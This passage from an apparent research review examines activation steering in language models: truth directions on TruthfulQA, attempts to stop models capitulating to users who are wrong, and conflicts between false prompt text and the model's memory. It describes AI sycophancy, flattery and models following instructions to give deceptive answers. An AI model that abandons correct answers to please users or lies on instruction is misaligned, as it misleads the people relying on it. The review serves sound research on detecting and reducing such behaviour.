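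The team that created the binary version similarly distinguishes two influences on a TruthfulQA score, background knowledge and a "truthful orientation", which is a tendency to give the literal truth rather than repeat what people often say. Chat models score substantially higher than base models of similar general ability, which suggests that training can improve this orientation separately from knowledge. Steering may do the same. ITI improved scores in most TruthfulQA categories, with no single category responsible for the gain, and the same directions slightly improved multiple-choice accuracy on three other benchmarks.

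Scores could also rise without a more truthful orientation if steering made the model more likely to contradict popular beliefs. Such a model would improve in most categories of a benchmark about misconceptions but do worse on questions where the popular belief is correct. The transfer results are evidence against a large effect of this kind, though steering barely changed the odds of correct answers on SimpleQA.

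### What a fair test would include

A fair test would compute the direction from one dataset, choose the steering strength on another, and measure the effect on factual questions from neither. The model should write its own answers, and the grader should compare them with a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues show that this kind of grading is practical. On difficult mathematics problems, they measured how closely several grading methods agreed with a reliable rule-based check, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was .98 when DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, graded with the reference answer, .72 when it graded without it, and only .26 when the problems were made multiple-choice.

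For each question, researchers should record whether the model was right, was wrong or declined to answer, both before and after steering, so that corrections and new errors don't cancel out. They should also sample several answers per question from the unsteered model to find which questions it sometimes gets right. If steering helps the model use information it already has, most of the corrections should be on those questions.

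The test questions should include many where the popular belief is true and the right answer is a plain "yes". Lin and colleagues' control questions would be useful because they keep the form of the originals but remove the misconception. For multiple-choice tests, researchers can use the cleaned pairs and the set with reversed cues.

The comparison should also include an instruction to answer accurately, a random direction with the same side effects, and a direction for style. To compute the style direction, researchers could rewrite true statements with more negation and hedging while keeping their meaning. If pushing along this direction raised the TruthfulQA score as much as the truth direction did, the truth direction's gain would not be evidence that the model tracks truth better.

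## Can steering stop a model from giving in to a user who is wrong?

A model may answer a question correctly and then abandon the answer as soon as the user objects. Steering wouldn't need to supply new facts in such cases, because the model has already produced the right answer. In small models, steering a few attention heads has reduced these reversals, in one case by about half. But it's unclear whether this makes the model better at telling what is true or only less agreeable, and steering along some directions also makes a model reject correct statements.

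### Does the right answer form before the model gives in?

One hypothesis is that the model works out the right answer as usual and later layers override it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven models of around 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to each question, always naming a wrong option. On average, the models chose that option 63.7% of the time, though this figure includes questions they would have got wrong anyway. The user's claims of expertise changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model.

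To follow the choice through the layers, the researchers applied the model's output step to each layer's activation, which gives a score l for each of the four options. They then rescaled the score of option x:

DS(x) = (lₓ − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

If the four scores are 1, 2, 3 and 5, the option scoring 3 gets (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the user's opinion made little difference in the first ten layers. Between about layers 16 and 19, the model came to favour the right answer if the user had stated no opinion, and the user's wrong answer if the user had stated one.

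Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge, but in their measurements the model never strongly preferred the right answer when the user stated an opinion, so later layers had no such preference to override. The method could also miss a representation of truth, because it only detects how an activation would affect the choice of letter.

Wang and colleagues also patched activations at the layers where the model's preference shifted, and report that this can reduce sycophancy, so these layers affect the outcome. But a patch from a run without the user's opinion would carry over that run's preference for the right answer, so it can't show that the right answer was already present in the run with the opinion. The attention heads that Pandey identified are better evidence that some information about truth remains, because their output distinguishes true from false both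 in plain statements and in claims made by a user.

### Steering a few attention heads

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, then expressed polite doubt, for example with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They measured the flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that became wrong. They also trained logistic regression probes to distinguish dialogues where the model gave in from those where it held firm. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream at layer 15 was 99.6% accurate. Only a few attention heads, in the middle layers, supported accurate probes.

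The researchers then pushed activations away from sycophancy along the probes' directions. They compared this with pushing along random directions and with a system prompt that told the model to stay truthful and not to agree blindly with incorrect statements. All figures are percentages.

| Intervention | Gemma, flip rate | Gemma, second answer right | Llama, flip rate | Llama, second answer right |
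|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 42.6 | 51.7 | 37.2 |
| System prompt | 40.7 | 48.1 | 37.5 | 48.2 |
| Random direction, heads | 45.1 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 39.0 |
| Probe direction, heads | 34.4 | 53.6 | 25.0 | 49.3 |
| Probe direction, feed-forward part | 43.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 39.8 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2 | 46.9 | 44.2 | 39.0 |

Steering with the nearly perfect residual-stream probe hardly changed Gemma's flip rate. In Llama, it lowered the rate about as much as random directions did elsewhere in the model. Accurate probes can steer badly for general reasons, but this one may also have had an easy task. In the paper's example, the model writes "My apologies" when it gives in and "I understand your doubt" when it holds firm. A probe with access to the reply could detect the apology without representing what made the model give in.

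The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If that is the size, Gemma reversed 35 of its 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with the heads steered, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama's reversals fell from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, which is much harder to explain by chance.

By the same counts, the system prompt looks better than its flip rates suggest, because it preserved about as many correct answers as steering did. With the prompt, Gemma gave 103 correct first answers instead of 86, so more answers could flip from right to wrong. It was right both before and after the objection on 61 questions with the prompt, 59 with steered heads and 51 with neither. For Llama, the numbers were 60, 63 and 41.

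In Gemma, steering the heads also increased the number of wrong first answers that the model corrected after the objection, from 19 of 78 to 29 of 74. If the push only made the model less likely to change its answers, it should have reduced these corrections. But a random push also raised them, to 25 of 82, so the increase is weak evidence that the direction helps the model identify the right answer.

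Steering the heads had a smaller effect on other benchmarks. Gemma's flip rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Llama's fell from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU, where the system prompt worked equally well, and from 53.4% to 46.7% on ARC.

### Is the sycophancy direction a truth direction in reverse?

Genadi and colleagues found that steering Gemma against the sycophancy direction made it flip its answers less often. Steering it along a truthful direction, of the kind Li and colleagues had used for inference-time intervention, made both its first and second answers more accurate but barely changed how often it flipped. This suggests that giving in is not simply a failure to represent the truth.

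Across heads, the truth and sycophancy directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22, and about a third of the 32 most accurate heads were the same for both. We would expect a negative value if giving in partly means moving away from truth. But the overlap is small, since moving an activation one unit against sycophancy moves it only 0.22 units toward truth on average. Genadi and colleagues conclude that different mechanisms govern factual accuracy and resistance to pressure.

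The flip rate alone doesn't establish this, because truth and deference could also affect a single decision. Let k be the strength of the model's preference for the right answer and d the pull of the user's objection. The model's first answer is right if k is above 0, and the model keeps it if k is above d. Suppose 100 questions have values of k spread evenly from −5 to 5.

| | Right at first | Lost after objection | Flip rate | Still right |
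|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering (d = 2) | 50 | 20 | 40% | 30 |
| Truth push (k rises by 1) | 60 | 20 | 33% | 40 |
| Less deference (d = 1) | 50 | 10 | 20% | 40 |

The truth push saves ten answers, but it also adds ten weakly held ones that the model then gives up. Both answers become more accurate, while the flip rate changes much less. So the Gemma results are good evidence that truth and deference are separate influences, but they don't show that the two act through separate mechanisms.

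Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, distinguished genuine agreement, where the model repeats a user's true claim, from sycophantic agreement, where it repeats a false claim even though it answers the question correctly when asked neutrally. They used simple arithmetic and factual statements, and computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour by comparing replies that showed it with all other replies.

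In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 this had fallen to 0.07. Pushing toward sycophantic agreement raised its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the largest effect on another behaviour averaged 1.0 point. Pushing against genuine agreement lowered its rate by 8.7 points, with a side effect of 0.4 points. Flattery had a third direction, nearly perpendicular to both. Two smaller models gave similar results. Together, these findings suggest that sycophantic and genuine agreement can be steered separately.

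Separate steering doesn't require a special sycophancy feature, though. A simple model with only two features, agreement and truth, would produce the same pattern. Suppose a reply that agrees with the user adds a to the activation and one that disagrees subtracts a, while a true reply adds t and a false one subtracts t. Genuine agreement then gives a + t and sycophantic agreement a − t. With equal numbers of all four kinds of reply, the two directions point along a + t and a − t. If a and t are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between the directions is

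(|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²)

This value is close to 1 when agreement has a much larger effect on the activation than truth does, and 0 when the two effects are equal. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the model mainly separated agreement from disagreement in the early layers, so the drop from 0.99 to 0.07 could simply mean that truth had a larger effect in later layers.

The two features could also explain the selective steering. A push along a − t favours both agreement and falsehood. If the user's claim is false, both effects make the model more likely to repeat it. If the claim is true, the effects oppose each other and may cancel, leaving genuine agreement almost unchanged. Applying the same push to questions where the user has made no claim would test this explanation. If the direction includes −t, the model should give more false answers. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how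 sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

Their main tests also made models more sycophantic, not less. The tests used only questions the model could answer, and without steering it almost never agreed with a false claim. On a harder set based on TruthfulQA, the model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies and with true claims in 6.2%. The sycophancy direction changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour, but so few replies agreed with true claims to begin with that this was an easy test of whether steering preserves such agreement.

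### When steering also removes correct agreement

A fair test has to include users who are right, because a model that contradicted everything would never give in to a mistaken user. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct both sides of 25 topics in separate prompts. The user might claim that the Earth is flat in one prompt and that it is round in another. In each prompt, Buchan instructed the model to reply as a friend in a casual conversation and say whether it agreed.

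On seven topics, such as whether cats or dogs are better, the model agreed with the user an average of 93% of the time, whichever side the user took. It also agreed with correct statements of well-established facts 96% of the time. Buchan then subtracted the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement, and added the difference at layer 8.

Steering reduced agreement on the seven sycophantic topics by 88.9% and agreement with correct facts by 14.3%. The model became less likely to confirm, for example, that the Earth is round or that the Moon landing happened. The two reductions differed by 74.6 points, compared with 7.3 points for a random direction tested on some of the items, so the steering direction mainly reduced shallow agreement. In a separate test of different steering strengths, agreement with correct facts was 72% at the same strength.

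Sycophantic and factual agreement varied along largely different directions at layer 8, so the activations contained information that could distinguish them. But the steering direction overlapped about equally with both. Buchan suggests that intervening on individual attention heads might separate them better.

This experiment provides little evidence about whether steering stops a model from giving in on facts. Six of the seven topics were matters of taste or opinion, and the model already rejected the false version of well-established facts more than 94% of the time. When Buchan removed the instruction to act as a friend, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% without any steering. Under this neutral prompt, steering at half the strength cut agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%.

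### Can a probe tell in advance that a model will give in?

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a sycophancy direction in activations recorded just before the model replied to an objection, when there was no apology yet for a probe to detect. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on TriviaQA questions with four kinds of objection, including simple doubt and an emotional appeal. The models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, respectively. After the same objections, the models corrected only about 13% of initially wrong answers.

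The researchers computed the direction by comparing cases where the model gave in with cases where it held firm on the same question, so that the question's subject wouldn't influence the direction. In a pilot with 52 cases from Qwen, the direction separated the two outcomes with an AUROC of .81, but they measured this on the same cases they had used to compute it. When they left a question out of the computation and then tested the direction on that question, the AUROC fell to .53, close to chance.

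With all the data, the best AUROC on held-out questions was .582 for Qwen and .548 for Llama, well below the .70 set in advance as the minimum for steering. Shuffling the labels put the threshold for beating noise at .574 for Qwen and .581 for Llama, so Qwen barely passed and Llama failed. The same procedure perfectly distinguished prompts with an objection from prompts without one, so it can find a direction when a strong one exists.

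A direction can separate its own training examples by chance because activations have so many dimensions. If the labels are meaningless and the activations vary equally in m independent dimensions, a difference in means computed from n examples has an expected AUROC on those same examples of roughly

Φ(√(2m/n))

At one layer in Qwen, the AUROC was .79 with 52 cases, which corresponds to an m of about 17. The formula then predicts .62 with 355 cases, which is what Aamir and Bin Adil found. So noise alone could explain both the apparent signal and its decline as the data grew.

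They had decided to steer only if the direction passed their test, and it failed, so they didn't steer. Their result doesn't contradict the success with attention heads, because they examined smaller models and only the residual stream at the last token before the reply. A direction can also change a behaviour without predicting when it will occur, so they still don't know whether steering with this one would make the model less sycophantic. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust sycophancy directions that researchers have tested only on the examples used to find them.

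### Pushing toward doubt

Steering may also reduce sycophancy by giving the model a more critical character. *Playing Devil's Advocate* tested ready-made vectors for the roles of skeptic, devil's advocate and judge on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, and compared them with a targeted vector computed from pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. It measured sycophancy as the log probability of the answer that matches the user's opinion minus that of the other answer. On average, the role vectors achieved 68% of the targeted vector's reduction in Gemma and 98% in Qwen, although their absolute cosine similarity with the targeted vector was at most 0.17.

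The 98% result for Qwen is less impressive than it looks, because random vectors at the same strength also reduced sycophancy. The three role vectors reduced it by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more than the random average. The questions were about philosophical opinions, so the test didn't measure whether the model kept to the truth. On 16 factual claims, half of them false, Qwen was right every time, both with the skeptic or judge vector and without steering. The vectors therefore did no visible harm, but this test couldn't show whether they correct errors.

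Other studies have tried to separate deference from the wording of the answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used opinion questions in which the sycophantic answer was option A half the time, so its direction could not just represent a preference for a letter. Some of these questions offer "Agree" and "Disagree", so the direction could still represent a general tendency to answer "Agree". Questions in which the user rejects a claim can test this, because the sycophantic answer is then "Disagree". Steering toward sycophancy should make that answer more likely, while steering toward the word "Agree" should make it less likely.

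Yang and colleagues also steered three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 20 open-ended prompts that expressed misguided beliefs. Another model rated the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Steering toward sycophancy raised the average rating from 23 to 50 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tülu 3, but barely changed it in OLMo 3. Steering away from sycophancy lowered the ratings by 5 to 11 points, and only OLMo 3's drop of 11 was clearly larger than its margin of error. In SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, steering therefore increased sycophancy much more than it reduced it.

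Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, count an answer as sycophantic only to the extent that the user's stated belief changes it. If s is the model's score for the answer the user favours minus its score for the alternative, they measure

belief push = s with the stated belief − s without it

If s is 1.5 with the user's stated belief and 0.5 without it, the belief push is the difference, 1.0. A model that would agree just as strongly without the stated belief has a belief push of zero. A direction is found by comparing activations with and without the stated belief while keeping the answer the same. This cancels the effect of the answer, including whether it is true.

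They tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward components for each token. Subtracting a fixed amount of the belief direction reduced sycophancy but consistently lowered scores on knowledge and reasoning tests. They then subtracted an amount proportional to how much of the direction was present, which is directional ablation with an adjustable strength. This method and a trained version that learns when to intervene removed up to 90% of the belief push. School mathematics scores mostly held up, but MMLU scores still fell.

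These results on opinions may not carry over to facts. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemma-3-12B represents sycophancy about facts and about opinions in a more unified way than Llama-3.1-8B does. A vector that reduces the echoing of political views might therefore protect factual answers in one model but not in another.

### Suppressed truth or a tendency to defer?

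If sycophancy means suppressing the truth, the model should still represent the user's claim as false while agreeing with it. Existing experiments establish only that the model can give the right answer when nobody objects. Pandey's results on attention heads suggest that the model retains some information about the right answer after the user makes a false claim. But in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the preference for the right answer never became strong, and in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on other kinds of truth barely detected sycophantic lies.

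The evidence for a separate tendency to defer is stronger. Models defer even on matters of taste, where they have no truth to suppress. A direction in which the answer's truth cancels out can also remove most of the effect of a user's stated belief. In Gemma-3-4B, the truthful direction improved answers without making the model much more resistant to objections, and the most influential heads attended more to the user's disagreement and the model's apology than other heads did.

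Models may learn to give in to users who are wrong from their training data. In the three model families that Yang and colleagues studied, models trained only to imitate example conversations already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after training on preferences between replies. They could have learned to go along with users without first learning to hide a correct answer.

The two accounts are compatible, because deference could outweigh a truth signal that remains intact. The best explanation at present is that knowledge and deference both influence the answer, and that steering can weaken deference without making the model better at recognizing truth. To test whether the truth signal stays intact, researchers could find a truth direction that reliably changes the model's judgments when no user has expressed a view, then measure activations along it as the model gives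 in. If the user's false claim stays on the "false" side, the model is deferring, and reducing deference should restore the right answer. If the claim moves to the "true" side, the user's objection has changed what the model represents as true, and researchers would have to correct the activation along that direction.

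## Can steering make a model resist false text in its prompt?

A model can encounter falsehoods in a retrieved document, a set of examples or an article it has to summarize, as well as from a user who insists on them. Steering can make models rely less on such text. In one model, it raised the share of answers that came from the model's own knowledge from 33% to 81%. But the directions used for this control whether the model answers from the prompt or from its own knowledge, so steering toward its own knowledge can also make it ignore true text.

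### When the prompt and the model's knowledge disagree

If a prompt says that the capital of France is London, a model asked for the capital can answer from the prompt (London) or from its memory, the knowledge stored in its weights during training (Paris). Researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

Following the prompt is often right. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) points out that what a model learned may be outdated or wrong. People also often supply documents because they want the model to use them. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) predicts that a model's memory can also conflict with itself on facts that change over time or that people dispute, because the training text contains contradictory versions of them.

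Whether a model should rely on its prompt or its memory can change within one conversation. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) gives the example of a newspaper opinion piece. A model asked for the article's main argument should stick to the text. If the user then asks for criticisms of that argument, the model should draw more on its memory, because the article may present misleading claims as established fact.

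### Copying errors from examples

In an early study, *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 examples of a classification task with consistently wrong labels, such as positive reviews labeled negative and vice versa. They then applied the model's output step to each layer's activation to see which label scored highest at that layer.

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, accuracy was similar with right and wrong examples up to about layer 13. After that, it rose with right examples and fell with wrong ones. The researchers then set the output of parts of the later layers to zero. The table shows average accuracy on 14 tasks.

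| Zeroed after layer 16 | Wrong examples | Right examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Feed-forward parts | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Late attention heads therefore caused most of the damage that zeroing could undo. Zeroing the late layers helped much less in two other models, raising accuracy on prompts with wrong examples by 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 points in GPT-NeoX.

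Halawi and colleagues suspected heads that look back at earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. In a toy task where the examples label vegetables "sport", such a head attends to "sport" when the model has to classify "beet". They scored each head by

attention to labels of same-class examples − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of labels − 1)

With three possible labels, a head that puts 60% of its attention on same-class labels and 20% on the others scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. Zeroing the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with right examples and prompts with wrong ones by an average of 38.9% on the 14 tasks, with little loss of accuracy when the examples were right. Zeroing five random heads barely helped. The researchers had chosen the heads using only the toy task, so these heads seem to copy labels in many kinds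 of task.

The middle layers' preference for the right label depended on what the labels meant. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in one task, the middle layers did no better than chance. This suggests that the model first classifies the text as usual and then copies the pattern in the examples. The intervention blocks this copying whether or not the examples are wrong, and a user who relabels the classes consistently may want the model to use the new labels.

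### From a premise to a conclusion

A truth direction might help a model resist false text if later layers use it to determine which statements the model relies on. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested part of this idea with school science questions. In one prompt, the question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. Two premises follow, both labeled correct: that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. The prompt ends with one of the two answers, also labeled correct.

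The researchers shifted Llama-2-13B's representation of the premises toward "false" by changing its activations at the word "correct" and the full stop after it, in layers 8 to 14. The probe's truth score then fell by up to about ten percentage points for the answer that follows from the premises, and rose for the answer that contradicts them. If the change had simply carried over into later tokens, both scores should have moved the same way. So the model seems to use a premise's position along the truth direction when it evaluates later text.

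Pushing along the logistic regression direction had a smaller effect than pushing along the difference in means. Unlike in Marks and Tegmark's experiment, all the pushes had the same length, so a shorter push can't explain the result. However, Schouten and colleagues measured each effect with the same direction used for the push. The logistic regression direction may therefore be worse at changing the premise or worse at detecting the effect on the answer. The experiment also didn't measure whether the model's own answers changed.

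Their other results suggest that truth readings offer little protection against false text. In Llama-2-7B, a difference-in-means probe assigned an average probability of .71 to answers that follow from the premises when the prompt labeled those premises correct. When the prompt labeled the same premises incorrect, the average fell to .54, close to the .49 without any premises. A model that relied on its own knowledge of the premises would have ignored the false label. Premises made of random letters also moved the probe's output, on average 68% as far as the real ones did.

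### Truth readings that change with the prompt

An instruction to deceive can change a model's activations as well as its answers. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label statements True or False under neutral, truthful and deceptive instructions. On plain statements, the deceptive instruction cut accuracy from 97% to 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 98% to 16% in Gemma-2-9B. Other models followed it less reliably, with accuracy falling only to 60% in Llama-3.1-70B and to 92% in Mistral-7B.

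For each of the three instructions, Long and colleagues trained probes to predict the True or False label that the instruction called for. The probes were accurate in all three conditions, especially around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers conclude that the model keeps its information about the facts and that later layers reverse the answer. The probe results don't establish this, because a probe trained to predict the answer can succeed by detecting the answer the model is about to give, even if the model no longer represents the truth at that point.

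They also split the activations into component features. In Llama, deceptive and truthful instructions produced sharply different features between layers 10 and 16, while neutral and truthful instructions produced similar features throughout. The study included no interventions, so it doesn't show whether these changes cause the false answers. Campbell and colleagues' patching experiment on instructed lying provides stronger evidence on that question.

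Truth readings can also change without any instruction to lie. According to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a model can represent a claim as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. This happens even when researchers replay a script that a different model wrote. The change mostly affects claims relevant to the conversation. If the model has come to represent a false claim as true, steering it toward "true" might reinforce the claim instead of correcting it.

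### A direction that selects the source

Minder and colleagues looked for a direction that controls whether a model answers from its prompt or its memory. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts that contained a false statement, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the statement or to rely on it alone. Patching the attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 at the last token was enough to switch which of the two the model used. The answer from the prompt became likely only after layer 24, so the model seems to select between prompt and memory before it retrieves the answer.

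The researchers then searched layer 16 for a single direction u of length 1. They adjusted u until copying only the component along it, from a run with the opposite instruction, made the model switch its answer. To steer without any instruction, they replaced the activation h with

h − (u·h)u + cu

where c is −6 for memory and +6 for the prompt. This sets the component along u to a fixed value. If the component is 2, choosing memory lowers it by 8, and if it is already −5, by only 1.

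Minder and colleagues counted a question as correct only if the model gave the right answer for both sources, such as "Paris" from memory and "London" from the prompt. A model that always followed its prompt would score zero. The fine-tuned model scored 95% with written instructions and 83% with steering alone. The original instruct model scored 73% when steered with the same direction, well above its score with written instructions. They also found effective directions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Models followed the prompt better when they could copy the answer from it than when they had to use its statement in a calculation.

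A source direction should behave differently from a truth direction when the prompt is right and the model's memory is wrong.

| Prompt | Memory | Push toward memory | Ideal push toward truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Right | True answer | True answer |
| True | Outdated | False answer | True answer |

Minder and colleagues tested only the situation in the first row, where answering from memory always gives the truth, so their results can't fully distinguish the two kinds of direction. The order of the layers favours a source direction, because the choice between prompt and memory seems to happen before there is an answer to evaluate. Prompts that correct an outdated belief would test this directly.

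The same overlap can contaminate a truth direction. If every prompt in the training data is false, the true answers all come from memory, so the difference in means also encodes the answer's source. Adding an equal number of true prompts that contradict the model's memory should cancel the source component, just as negated statements cancel the association between a city and its country.

### Steering back to memory

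A simpler method also works. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, ran models on questions they could answer correctly unaided, first alone and then after a false passage. They used the difference in mean activations between the two as a steering direction at the question's last token. For each source, memory or the passage, the table shows the percentage of answers that gave only that source's answer, before and after steering toward it.

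| Model | Toward memory | Toward the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 → 56.8 | 49.4 → 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 → 54.6 | 36.7 → 56.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8 → 80.9 | 52.6 → 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2 → 59.0 | 45.8 → 60.2 |

Some errors persisted even under strong steering. After a prompt that placed Antarctica's George V Coast in Africa, the model kept answering "Africa" at every steering strength shown.

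The direction may mostly represent whether the prompt contains a passage. Lou and colleagues computed similar directions from irrelevant passages, which don't conflict with the model's memory. On one dataset, steering with the original direction raised the share of remembered answers from 16% to 87%, and the irrelevant-passage direction raised it to 74%. The conflict adds to the effect, but much of the effect could come from making the model act as if it had seen only the question.

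*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports that, in smaller models, steering restored the remembered answer in up to 66% of cases for Gemma-2-2B and up to 36% for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. This took a steering strength of 30, while steering toward copying the prompt used a strength of 3. The two strengths aren't directly comparable because the tests started from different passages, one authoritative and the other vague.

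### The cost when the prompt is right

Steering a model toward its memory by a fixed amount helps only if the prompt is wrong more often than memory when the two conflict. Suppose steering switches 20% of answers from the prompt's version to the remembered one, regardless of which is true. If the prompt is wrong in 90% of conflicts, steering corrects 18% of answers and makes 2% wrong, so accuracy rises by 16 points. If the prompt is wrong in only 20% of conflicts, steering corrects 4% and makes 16% wrong, so accuracy falls by 12 points.

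Lou and colleagues didn't measure this drawback, because they kept only questions that the models could answer from memory. On four datasets without any conflicting passage, the push toward memory lowered accuracy from 100% to between 81% and 98%. Memory was the only source available in these tests, so the push also causes some general damage.

Much of the research aims to do the opposite and make models follow the documents they receive, which can make them repeat falsehoods. In one of Lou and colleagues' tests, the documents were deliberately false and repeating their answers counted as success. Steering raised Llama's score on this test from 62% to 82%. In Goyal and Daumé's experiment, steering models toward supplied text also made distracting passages more misleading.

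Minder and colleagues suggest adaptive steering, in which the model determines when to use its prompt. That requires judging whether the text is true, and a source direction doesn't provide that information. A truth probe might provide it if researchers ran the model on each claim separately, so that the rest of the prompt couldn't affect the probe's output. They could then steer the model toward its memory only when the probe classified a claim as false. This would still fail when the model's memory is outdated, because the probe would probably classify a correct update as false.
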